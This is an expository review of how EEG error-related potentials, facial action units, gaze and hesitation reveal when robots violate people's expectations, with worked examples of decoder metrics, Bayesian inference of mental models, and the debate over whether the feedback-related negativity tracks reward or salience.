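# Brain, face and gaze signals of surprise as evidence of what people expect from robots

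## What a violated expectation is and how a robot could notice it

People who watch or work beside a robot form expectations about what it will do next. When it does something else, their brain activity, faces, gaze and movements change a fraction of a second to several seconds later. Researchers in human-robot interaction record these changes to detect when a robot has violated people's expectations, and some use the results to help the robot learn.

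*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, describes a simple way for a robot to notice a violated expectation. People sat half a metre from Baxter, a robot with jointed arms and a screen for a face. Each wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A light marked one of two targets as correct, and Baxter then swung its arm sideways towards one of them. In some trials, chosen at random, it went for the wrong one. The watcher only had to judge silently whether the choice was correct, while a computer searched the EEG for an error-related potential (ErrP), a brief change in the signal after a person makes, sees or hears of an error. If the computer found one, the arm switched to the other target and the face on the screen changed from neutral to embarrassed.

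The watcher knew which target was right and assumed Baxter was supposed to reach for it. A person's mental model of a robot consists of such beliefs about its goals, abilities and situation, which the person uses to predict what it will do. People bring much of this model with them to the interaction. *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing gestures, notes that expectations formed about human partners do not necessarily apply to robots. A robot violates an expectation when it does something the mental model made unlikely or fails to do something the model made likely, as when a person holds out a cup and the robot does not take it.

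A robot can violate an expectation without doing anything wrong. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with a sharp, exactly calculated move. The move may be the best one available given the car's sensors and steering, but it seems reckless to the passenger, who assumes the car has a human driver's abilities.

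Explicability is the degree to which a robot's behaviour matches what a person expects of it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) define it formally in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. They distinguish the model the robot uses to plan from the person's model of the robot. The person's model yields a set of expected plans. The score of a robot plan π depends on its distance D(π, π′) to the closest expected plan π′, and rises as that distance falls. A plan that matches any expected plan therefore gets the top score, however many others the person also thought possible.

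To measure how explicable a plan is, Kulkarni and colleagues asked people to mark each action as explicable or not, and took the share of explicable actions as the plan's score. In one example, a car turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. Two of the three actions make sense to other drivers, so the score is two thirds. If the indicator had come first, all three actions would have made sense. A distance that compares only the sets of actions in two plans, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, would be zero here because it ignores order. Kulkarni and colleagues combine it with two other distances, one over the links by which an action makes the next one possible and one over the sequence of states the plan passes through.

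According to Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot with an estimate of the person's model can use it in two ways. It can choose a plan closer to the one the person expects, even if that plan is somewhat worse, or it can keep its own best plan and explain it so that the person's model changes. The car could change lanes gently, or tell the passenger beforehand how precisely it steers. Matching expectations has limits, because people may expect things that the robot cannot do or can do only with great effort. For simple movements, designers can often assume that people expect a roughly straight path. For tasks with many steps there is no such default, so someone has to find out what people expect.

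### Asking people and reading their reactions

The obvious way to find out whether a robot's action violated a person's expectations is to ask them. In an interview or questionnaire, they can say what they expected instead and why the action looked wrong to them. A rating or button press gives less detail but ties the judgement to a moment, and the person at least knows they are giving it.

The problem is mostly timing. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) observe in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* that researchers often wait until the end of a task to ask questions, so as not to interrupt it, and the answers then average over everything the robot did. A designer learns little from them about which of forty actions went wrong. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* that relying on users to report problems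 also causes delays, which can prevent a timely recovery.

Implicit feedback is information about a robot's behaviour taken from reactions that a person did not intend as instruction. Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are attractive for robot learning because they arise automatically and involuntarily, so a system can gather evaluations without stopping the task (*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, 2025). In *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) sort errors by who recognises them, and see the best opportunity for using people's reactions in errors that the people around the robot notice but the robot does not.

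Reactions are harder to interpret than answers, though. A person may frown at the robot, at the light or at a thought of their own. Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat such cues as correlates of failure and to avoid reading a fixed meaning into them. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes false alarms as a known weakness of systems that interpret people's reactions without the context. Reading reactions also takes effort. A session with Baxter took about an hour and a half, including fitting a cap with 48 electrodes. In the sessions where the EEG steered the arm, the first block of 50 trials was used only to gather training data from that person.

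### The signals and their time scales

EEG measures brain activity millisecond by millisecond, and an ErrP is typically detectable within half a second of a person seeing the error. A single response is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity, so neuroscientists usually average over many trials. Averaging reduces random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred trials cut it to a tenth. A robot that has to correct a single reach can't do this because it has only one trial.

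Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks blood flow in the outer brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp and estimating the blood's oxygen level from the light that returns. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity and peaks around five seconds after the event. That is too late to stop a robot's arm in mid-reach, but it may be soon enough to judge a longer stretch of behaviour.

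Cameras pick up social signals, which are visible or audible reactions such as a smile, frown, head movement, glance or remark. Researchers describe faces using facial action units, which are coded movements of particular muscles, such as those that raise the inner brow. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used software that estimates, thirty times a second, the presence of 18 units and the intensity of 17. An expression takes some tenths of a second to form and may last several seconds.

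The eyes can jump to an unexpected object in about a fifth of a second. The pupil widens more slowly, over roughly a second, and it also responds to changes in light. Hesitation, a pause or slowing in what the person was doing, lasts from a few tenths of a second to several seconds and shows most clearly when the person is already moving. Outside the laboratory, these reactions are mixed together with other behaviour. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), the observers' list of behaviours for customers of a coffee-serving robot includes freezing, looking away and a shocked expression, along with laughing, leaning in and using the phone.

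### Decoders and how to score them

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into input for a machine. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) divides these interfaces into three kinds. Active ones are controlled by deliberate mental effort, such as imagining a movement. Reactive ones use the brain's response to a stimulus. Passive ones monitor brain activity that the person is not using to control anything. Alimardani and Hiraki count error detection as passive, as do Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, because people produce the response without trying to. An ErrP does still follow an event, as the responses used in reactive systems do, and the Baxter experiment is a borderline case because its participants' explicit task was to judge every reach.

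The decoder is a trained classifier that estimates from a stretch of signal whether the person perceived an error or was surprised. To train it, researchers record the signal during many events of two known kinds, and an algorithm fits a rule that separates the two sets of recordings. Most ErrP decoders also need the time of the event. To get that time, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues fixed a switch to the underside of Baxter's arm that opened the instant the arm left the table.

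Suppose a person watches 100 robot actions and perceives an error in 20 of them. A decoder raises an alarm on 15 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. Its sensitivity, the share of perceived errors it catches, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its specificity, the share of other actions on which it raises no alarm, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Even with 90% specificity, 8 of its 23 alarms, about one in three, are false, because a small false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms when most actions contain no perceived error.

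Most decoders output a score, and the designer chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Reducing the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the true case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is what chance would produce, and 1.0 means that every true case scores higher than every non-case.

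Accuracy can be very misleading when most test clips belong to one category. Parreira and colleagues organised a contest in which programs had to tell from a viewer's face whether the viewer was watching a failure or an uneventful video. Of the 326 test clips, 283 belonged to failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would be right 87% of the time but have a specificity of zero. The organisers' baseline program scored 0.504 on the average of sensitivity and specificity, barely above chance. In another task, programs had to tell from about two seconds of video whether the viewer expected an action to end badly. The organisers' baseline had an AUC of 0.564 on that task. Each of the three teams that submitted valid entries beat the baseline on at least one task.

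### Learning from reward

Many systems that use decoded reactions do so through reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. At each step the robot is in a state, such as the position of its arm and of the objects on the table. It takes an action, such as moving its hand to the left, and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the result was. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, and the robot learns by changing the policy to increase its total reward over time. The task may give a reward only when the hand reaches its goal, which a robot acting at random may seldom achieve. Feedback along the way helps, and a person's reactions can provide it. The designer adds a weighted penalty to the task's reward whenever the decoder's output indicates that the person perceived an error. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human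 Brain Signals* (2025) applies this method to an arm with seven joints that must reach a point among obstacles, and varies the weight to see how much the human signal should count.

### Failure, perceived failure and surprise

What the robot learns from such a penalty depends on what the person was reacting to. It is easy to confuse the robot failing, the person thinking it failed, and the person being surprised.

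Whether a robot has failed depends on what it was supposed to do. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* cites a definition of failure as a "degraded state of ability" that makes behaviour deviate from correct functioning. In that study, the robot has to detect organised objects and convey to its human partner what it has registered. If the camera image is overexposed, the robot can overlook a white glue bottle and leave it out of what it conveys. *Helping or watching it happen*, which describes failures in a turn-taking game, stresses that people have to work out whether something has gone wrong, and why, from the robot's visible behaviour and what they expected of it.

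Perceived failure is the person's own judgment, and it can differ a good deal from the facts. Cao and colleagues had observers mark up nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The observers counted 414 errors judged against the system's design and 224 judged from the user's side, where an error was counted when the user interrupted to correct the machine. The two sets overlap only in part, and users did not react to every error. In debates with the social robot, the design and user counts were almost equal, at 85 and 82, while in debates with the voice assistant they were 88 and 27. The topics differed as well as the machines, so the reason for this difference is unclear. The user count is probably too low, because it leaves out errors that people noticed but did not correct.

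People can also look uneasy when nothing has gone wrong. The *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) therefore labels robot mistakes and user awkwardness separately in sessions with a robot well-being coach.

Surprise means that a person's mental model made an event unlikely, whether the event was good or bad. The communication scholar Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory to explain how people respond when others break conversational norms. It holds that a deviation may be better or worse than expected. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* applies the theory to generative AI and notes that a positive deviation can improve a person's opinion. A robot that catches a falling glass surprises people without failing, but someone who has watched a robot drop ten cups is not surprised when it drops an eleventh. In most of the Baxter sessions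 where the EEG did not steer the arm, the arm reached for the wrong target half the time, so a wrong reach was no less likely than a right one. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the brain response marks the error or the surprise, but the answer is disputed.

Researchers do not always separate violated expectations from perceived failures. Cao and colleagues define an error from the user's perspective as a deviation from the user's mental model. This definition describes a violated expectation and would include pleasant ones. However, their observers marked attempts to correct the robot, which are closer to perceived failure.

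The labels used to train a decoder determine which of the three it can be said to detect. For Baxter, the label described the robot's behavior, specifically whether the arm had gone to the wrong target. In the face-reading contest, a clip was labeled "failure" if the video showed one, even if the viewer had missed it. The two-second clips were labeled with the viewer's own prediction of how the action would end. A decoder trained on failures may still respond to surprise if the two occurred together in the training data. A robot penalized based on such a decoder's output could learn to avoid the sharp lane change as well as real mistakes, because both startle the passenger.

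## What a reaction can reveal about a mental model

Even a perfect decoder could only detect that someone was surprised. To respond sensibly, the robot also needs some idea of what the person believed, which it has to infer from the reaction. Bayes' rule describes how to do this, and a few worked examples show how much the robot can infer from a single detection.

### From a reaction back to a belief

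If a person's mental model M assigns probability P(a | M) to a robot's action a, the surprise of that action is −log P(a | M), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a person thinks there is a 15 in 16 chance that a delivery robot will drive straight down a corridor and a 1 in 16 chance that it will take a detour. The detour then has a surprise of 4 bits, and driving straight has a surprise of less than 0.1 bits.

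Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a common way to specify P(a | M). They assume that people expect lower-cost plans more, with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β reflects how strictly the person expects the robot to minimise cost. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, and at very high values almost all the probability falls on the lowest-cost plans. Taking the negative logarithm gives a surprise of β × cost plus a constant, so each extra metre of detour adds the same amount of surprise. The constant grows with the number of good alternatives, so a detour surprises people more when the robot had many better routes available.

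The robot cannot observe M. It can only hold a probability P(M) for each model the person might have, and revise it after taking an action and seeing a reaction:

P(M | reaction, a) ∝ P(reaction | a, M) P(M)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning reverse appraisal. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review of how people read each other's emotions, gives a rule of the same form, with a person's beliefs and desires in place of M.

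Suppose a robot takes a detour because its usual corridor is blocked. Someone watching may know about the blockage, in which case there is a 10% chance that the detour surprises them. If they do not know, the chance is 90%. The decoder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8. It can raise an alarm by catching real surprise or by mistake, so the two cases work out as follows:

- The person does not know: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
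- The person knows: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

If the robot initially treats both cases as equally likely, one alarm from the decoder raises the probability that the person does not know from 50% to 74%. An alarm from a perfect decoder would raise it to 90%. If the decoder gives no alarm, the probability falls from 50% to 26%. A second alarm, if it were independent of the first, would raise the probability from 74% to 89%.

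### Why a second alarm adds less

Two alarms are independent if, given what the person believed at the start, one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Alarms from repeated detours are rarely independent, because the person learns from the first detour. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats people as observers who use Bayes' rule to work out a robot's goals from its movements. In one example, a robot arm exaggerated its path to the right to show that it was heading for the object on that side, and participants identified the goal sooner. Someone who sees a robot avoid a corridor can likewise guess that something is in the way.

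If the chance of surprise on the second trip drops from 90% to 20% for people who had not known about the blockage, they will set off an alarm 32% of the time, against 26% for people who knew all along. The second alarm then raises the probability that a person had not known from 74% to only 78%. That figure still describes what the person believed before the first trip. By now they may have worked out the reason for themselves and not need an explanation.

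A decoder can also repeat the same mistake. If a person turns their head whenever the robot rounds the corner, and the movement disturbs the EEG, two detections of surprise may both come from the movement, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

### When surprises are rare

Most of a familiar robot's actions in a working day surprise nobody. If 50 of its 1,000 actions surprise the person, the same decoder detects 40 of them and raises 190 false alarms on the other 950, so about 17% of its 230 alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 96%.

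Laboratory experiments make errors much more common than this. In *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials* (2018), Ehrlich and Cheng had people guess which object a robot had chosen, and about 35% of the rounds used to train the decoder ended in a mismatch. At that rate, 68% of the example decoder's alarms would be right. Ehrlich and Cheng give 20% as the usual rate of false feedback, and at that rate only half of the alarms would be right. A decoder can therefore become much less useful outside the laboratory even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

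The same problem affects the robot's conclusions about beliefs. The detour example assumed even odds that a passer-by was unaware of the blockage. If only 5% of passers-by are unaware, one alarm raises the probability that a given person is unaware to just 13%.

### One alarm, several possible beliefs

Even a better decoder would not solve a further problem, which is that people can be surprised by the same action for different reasons. Suppose the robot went round by the loading bay. One person is surprised because they did not know the corridor was blocked. Another knew, but expected the robot to go through the lobby. A signal that shows only whether someone was surprised is the same in both cases. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Observations cannot be used to distinguish between two explanations that give them the same probability.

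Suppose the robot initially gives a 40% probability to "did not know", 20% to "knew, but expected the lobby" and 40% to "knew, and expected the loading bay". If the first two kinds of person are surprised 90% of the time and the third kind 10% of the time, an alarm changes these probabilities to 54%, 27% and 19%. The robot can be more confident that something was unexpected, but "did not know" is still twice as likely as "expected the lobby". More alarms from the same detour won't change that ratio as long as both kinds of person react alike.

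A graded signal might help distinguish between possible expectations. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* criticises earlier systems for wasting information by treating error-related potentials as on-off triggers. Someone who expected the lobby might have given the loading bay a 1 in 4 chance, or 2 bits of surprise, while someone unaware of the blockage might have given it 1 in 64, or 6 bits. To use the difference, the robot would need a decoder that measures how surprised people are and an estimate of how strongly this person tends to react.

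Sometimes a person's reaction can't reveal a definite belief about what a robot is doing, because they don't have one. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues imagine a manager watching an office robot that might be delivering coffee or mail. The manager also allows for a third possibility, that the robot is doing something they have not thought of. This "unknown" model gives every behaviour the same small probability. Suppose the manager starts with 45% on coffee, 45% on mail and 10% on unknown. The robot then surprises them by taking a route that has a probability of 0.1% under either delivery model and 5% under the unknown one. The probability of the unknown model rises to 85%, so the manager now has little idea what the robot is doing. Sreedharan and colleagues define explicability as proportional to the probability left on the definite models, here coffee and mail, which falls from 90% to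 15%.

A lack of surprise can be just as ambiguous. A route that suits both errands will not surprise the manager, so the robot cannot tell from that which errand the manager has in mind.

People face similar difficulties when they read each other. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, asked participants to infer what someone wanted and believed from their emotional reactions. Participants could infer desires in all conditions. When the person had observed the outcome without causing it, participants' success at inferring beliefs depended on whether they saw a reaction only to the actual outcome or also to the expected one. A robot that sees one reaction to one detour has only the reaction to the actual outcome, which is weaker evidence than having both.

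Faces reflect more than surprise. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists judgements that feed into an emotion, including whether the person got what they wanted, who caused the event, whether they could influence it and how likely it was. A frown at a delivery robot's detour may mean that the person expected it and is annoyed at waiting longer for a parcel.

### What would tell the beliefs apart

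The robot could try an action that only some of the possible beliefs would make surprising. If it goes through the lobby next time, someone who expected that route should stay calm, while the other two kinds of person should mostly be surprised. In the example, if the decoder detected no surprise, the probability of "expected the lobby" would rise from 27% to 51% and that of "did not know" would fall from 54% to 36%. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores what people learned from the first detour. The robot would also have to choose some routes for what they reveal, even if they are slower.

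*Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* describes an experiment by Zander and colleagues that used brain responses to errors to improve a cursor's movements towards a target. A system like this learns where the person wants the cursor to go, but not how they think the system works.

Where people look could narrow down what they expected of the robot. Someone who stares at the empty corridor is probably wondering why the robot avoided it, while someone who glances towards the lobby may have expected it to go there. *Signal or 'Noise'*, the field study of a coffee-serving robot, suggests that gaze and leaning in could indicate which objects are involved in an error, but it does not include a system that uses these cues.

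People sometimes say outright what they expected. When the coffee robot reached for a capsule, one customer said that they would have put the cup on first. Customers' remarks added information about 58% of the errors, but only 15% when the customer was alone. A robot working with one person may therefore get little information from speech unless it starts the conversation.

The robot could find out fastest by asking, "Did you know the corridor is blocked?" But the question interrupts the person and tells them about the blockage, which in effect explains the robot's behavior.

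### What the robot should do after an alarm

The robot can change its behaviour, explain it, ask a question or carry on. The best choice depends on what caused the alarm:

| Cause of the alarm | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The person does not know the corridor is blocked | Explain the blockage |
| The person expected the lobby, which is just as good a route | Use the lobby next time |
| The person expected the lobby, but the robot cannot open its door | Explain the limitation |
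| The corridor is clear again and the robot's map is out of date | Check, then change the route |
| The decoder made a mistake | Carry on |

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with cases where a user and a robot disagree about the state of the world. It stresses the ability to understand that someone else can hold a false belief. An alarm may reveal such a disagreement, but it doesn't show who is wrong, so a robot that always responds by explaining itself will sometimes defend an outdated map.

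Training a robot with a penalty for every alarm relies on the opposite assumption. If its detours surprised people, the penalties would push it towards the blocked corridor, even though a short explanation could have removed the surprise without changing a good route.

Whether the robot should say anything also depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person compared with leaving them confused. Suppose leaving an unaware person confused is four times as bad as taking up someone's attention with an explanation. The robot should then explain whenever the probability that the person is unaware exceeds one in four. The single alarm that led to a probability of 74% justifies an explanation, but the one that led to 13% does not. If there are several likely causes that call for different responses, asking the person a question may be worth the interruption.

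In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming*, Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot explain its plan when the one the person expects is unsafe, impossible or too inefficient. They call this model reconciliation. When a full explanation would take too much communication and no available plan matches expectations, they propose that the robot consider possible explanations while it plans, so it can choose a somewhat worse plan that needs less explaining. They also warn that too much communication can overload teammates, while too little can leave them unaware of what is happening.

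### What planning researchers built and what they proposed

All of these choices require some estimate of what the person expects. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) obtained one by asking people to label a robot's actions. Their robot looks for a plan that minimises the plan's cost plus a weighted distance from the plan the person expects. Since the person's model is hidden, they used the labels to estimate this distance. A labeller marks each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting or storing something, and leaves the label empty if the action makes no sense. A conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the steps of a sequence in context, learns to predict these labels for new plans.

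The researchers tested the method on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, one chosen only to minimize effort and the other also chosen for explicability. The viewers found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the least-effort plans. They gave the explicable plans an average of 9.65 out of 10 for being understandable, and the least-effort plans 6.92. The researchers had picked problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use. In at least one problem, the explicable plan took more effort because the robot had to move a heavy block that the least-effort plan left in place.

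In their 2024 book, Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach model-free because the robot needs only the labelling function, not a full model of the person's beliefs. This makes it practical, but the labels show only which actions looked odd. In the tower task, viewers could not see that a block was heavy. The robot could have told them and kept its more efficient plan, but nothing in the labels would have indicated that it should.

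Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues say that acquiring human mental models may be the hardest challenge in building robotic teammates. In their article, they mention EEG only as one communication channel in a test workspace and report no EEG results.

A companion paper, *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), describes the workspace in more detail. The researchers connected a consumer EEG headset to a robot and demonstrated a person stopping its arm by blinking. The blink was a deliberate command, so it is not evidence of surprise. They also tried to detect surprise when the robot picked the wrong letter while spelling a word with blocks, by looking for the P300, a voltage peak roughly 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. They reported "mixed results" and blamed the headset, which had no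 electrodes over the central area where the P300 is known to appear.

Their other demonstration used the headset's stress and excitement scores as a reward. The robot had to build a three-block tower from six blocks, one of which the person wanted to keep. It first learned the task in simulation, settling on a five-step solution after about 800 rounds. Training then continued with a person wearing the headset. Excitement added to the task's own reward, and stress subtracted from it. The researchers saw the robot explore new policies but reported unresolved problems getting the learning to settle. They called preliminary studies with fellow students promising and were still working towards a systematic evaluation.

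The paper describes an imagined factory where robots share a live mental model of every worker. Its system stored raw EEG, alerts and scores for states such as stress and engagement, but did not represent what a worker believed about the robot. This omission mattered little in the block task, because the person wanted one block left alone and the robot only had to change its behaviour. In the blocked corridor, however, the robot could not tell from a stress score whether it should explain itself.

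Other researchers have inferred more of the content of mental models, mainly from what people do. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, had people move an avatar past a virtual agent on a grid and found that their choices revealed information about their mental models of the agent. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) estimates a user's beliefs, goal and plan from their actions and the messages exchanged. For each possible state of mind, it generates actions the user might take and compares them with what the user did. It then updates its estimate using Bayes' rule and decides what to explain based on the result. An action can carry more information than a sign of surprise because people can act in many ways, and different beliefs lead to different actions.

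Researchers have mostly used EEG to judge the robot's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* uses error responses as a reward, and *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) cites a proposal to teach a prosthesis its user's preferences through EEG. Neither approach identifies the mistaken belief behind a person's surprise.

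## Whether the brain response marks an error or a surprise

Neuroscientists worked out the shape of the error-related potential (ErrP) by averaging EEG over many trials. They line up segments of the recording that start at the same kind of event, such as a wrong key press, and subtract the average for correct presses from the average for wrong ones. An average can be larger either because each response was larger or because the responses were more consistent in their timing.

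The shape of the brain response does not by itself show whether an error or a surprise caused it. In most experiments people make few errors, so an error is also unusual. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make errors common or good outcomes rare.

### The shape of the response

Many of these experiments use the flanker task. A participant presses a left or right key according to a symbol in the middle of the screen, while the symbols on either side sometimes correspond to the other key. After a wrong press, a negative peak called the error-related negativity appears over the front and centre of the scalp. Achanccaray and colleagues put it at around 80 milliseconds after the error. A weaker peak occurs even when people do not realise they pressed the wrong key.

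A larger positive wave follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds, further back on the head. It grows with the person's awareness of the error and resembles the P300, the voltage peak that follows unexpected events in general. EEG power also rises in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second) and then falls in the beta band (12 to 30 cycles per second).

In a guessing game, people learn how they did only from feedback. The feedback produces its own negative wave about 200 to 300 milliseconds later, called the feedback-related negativity (FRN). Most of the dispute about errors and surprise concerns the FRN, because experimenters can choose how often to give good and bad feedback but have much less control over how often people make mistakes.

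Researchers usually trace both negative waves to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Bellebaum and Daum (2008) linked the FRN to this region by calculating its source from the pattern of voltages on the scalp. Such calculations are uncertain because different arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same pattern outside it. Nieuwenhuis et al. (2005) tested the common assumption that the FRN arises in the rear part of this region. Most later calculations have also pointed to the midline of the frontal lobes, but brain-imaging studies of feedback have given mixed results.

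People also produce ErrPs when another person, a robot or a system they are operating makes the error, according to a review by Achanccaray and colleagues. In one set of studies from the review, a person made a gesture and a robot had to learn which action it called for, so a wrong action meant that the robot had misread a command. In another, a robot consulted people about which way to turn in a maze and then went a different way in 30% of the trials. People in these studies learn of the error by seeing what the robot does rather than by noticing a wrong movement of their own, so their situation is more like receiving feedback than pressing the wrong key.

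### Worse than expected, or not as expected

Holroyd and Coles proposed the reinforcement-learning theory of these responses in 2002. It builds on the finding that dopamine neurons briefly fire faster when things go better than expected and slower when they go worse. The difference between what happened and what the person expected is called a reward prediction error. According to the theory, dopamine carries this error to the anterior cingulate cortex, which uses it to improve later choices. A drop in dopamine releases activity there, which produces the negative wave recorded at the scalp. An unexpected success should have the opposite effect.

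Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, offer a different explanation, which they call the predicted response-outcome model. In this model the brain keeps a separate prediction for each possible outcome, good or bad. When an outcome occurs, it suppresses its own prediction. Predictions of things that did not happen remain active, and their total is the signal:

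negative surprise = Σ max(Vᵢ − Oᵢ, 0)

Here Vᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, and Oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. "Negative" means that an outcome did not occur, regardless of whether it would have been good or bad.

Suppose someone watches a robot that places cups on a shelf and knows how often it succeeds. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the two theories give these values:

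| Robot's success rate | What happens | Reward prediction error | Negative surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Success | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | Failure | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | Success | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% | Failure | −0.3 | 0.3 |

When only two outcomes are possible, negative surprise is the reward prediction error without its sign. Under both theories, a failure by the reliable robot should therefore produce a stronger response than a failure by the unreliable one. The theories differ on the unreliable robot's successes. An unexpected success should push the wave in the opposite direction from a failure under the reinforcement-learning theory, but under Alexander and Brown's theory it should produce an error-like response, larger than the one to the robot's usual failures.

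Alexander and Brown simulated this case with a flanker task in which 70% of the difficult trials ended in error. Correct trials then produced a stronger signal than errors, which is consistent with two earlier studies the paper cites. Alexander and Brown had fitted the model's seven free parameters only to people's reaction times and error rates in another task, not to brain data. The model therefore predicts only the direction of EEG effects, not their size.

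Their model also predicts a response to events that happen at the wrong time. When they delayed feedback by 400 milliseconds on a fifth of the trials, the simulated signal increased even though the feedback was otherwise as expected. They noted that this prediction still needed to be tested in experiments. If the prediction holds, a robot that does the right thing late could trigger a brain response similar to the response to a mistake.

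The original model covered only the outcomes of a person's own actions, so it did not apply to someone who merely watches a robot. In *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction*, Alexander and Brown (2014) later showed by simulation that the model can also learn to predict events that do not depend on the person's actions.

### Making good outcomes unexpected

Pain can help separate the theories, because being spared an expected shock is both surprising and welcome. In *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors*, Talmi, Atkinson and El-Deredy (2013) ran one session in which people could receive money and another in which they could receive painful shocks. A cue showed participants how likely the money or shock was, and a second signal then showed whether they would receive it.

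The wave was more negative when money unexpectedly failed to arrive than when it unexpectedly arrived, as both theories predict. But it was also more negative when pain was unexpectedly withheld than when it was unexpectedly delivered. The two negative waves had the same timing and position on the scalp. Talmi and colleagues concluded that the FRN reflects salience, meaning how much an outcome matters to the person, whether it is good or bad.

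Both sides of their comparison were unexpected, however, so the result shows only that the absence of something important gives a more negative wave than its arrival, not that every surprise produces the same wave. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found the same pattern with money alone. The wave was more negative when people missed a win than when they won, and more negative when they escaped a loss than when they lost. They suggest that the FRN may reflect whether an outcome is more or less than expected, rather than better or worse, as the older theory holds. If so, a robot that fails to take a cup might produce a clearer FRN than one that makes an extra, unexpected movement.

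Other researchers have found similar results. Garofalo, Maier and di Pellegrino, in *Mediofrontal negativity signals unexpected omission of aversive events*, taught people to expect shocks and then left some out. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, used money and shocks and also favoured the salience explanation. Soder and Potts used blasts of noise instead of shocks and again found a more negative wave when an expected blast did not come.

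### Results on the other side

Heydari's thesis, *Feedback Related Negativity* (2015), investigated why Talmi and colleagues' result differed from the many studies that supported the reinforcement-learning theory. Holroyd, one of the theory's two originators, supervised the thesis, and Talmi and El-Deredy helped with the experiment in Manchester. Heydari cites others, including Oliveira and colleagues (2007) and Ferdinand and colleagues (2012), who had argued that the response reflects surprise whatever the outcome, but suggests that the design of Talmi's experiment might explain its different result. Participants in that experiment made no choices. They also had to take in several features of each outcome at once, which may have obscured the usual response.

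In Heydari's version, 30 people turned left or right in a virtual maze. In half of the 160 trials they looked for 10 pence, and in the other half they tried to avoid a shock they had earlier set to feel like 7 out of 10. A picture of a fruit showed them the outcome. The wave was more positive when the fruit meant no shock than when it meant a shock, the opposite of what Talmi and colleagues had found. The effect also came later than the one for money, so it may not have been the same component.

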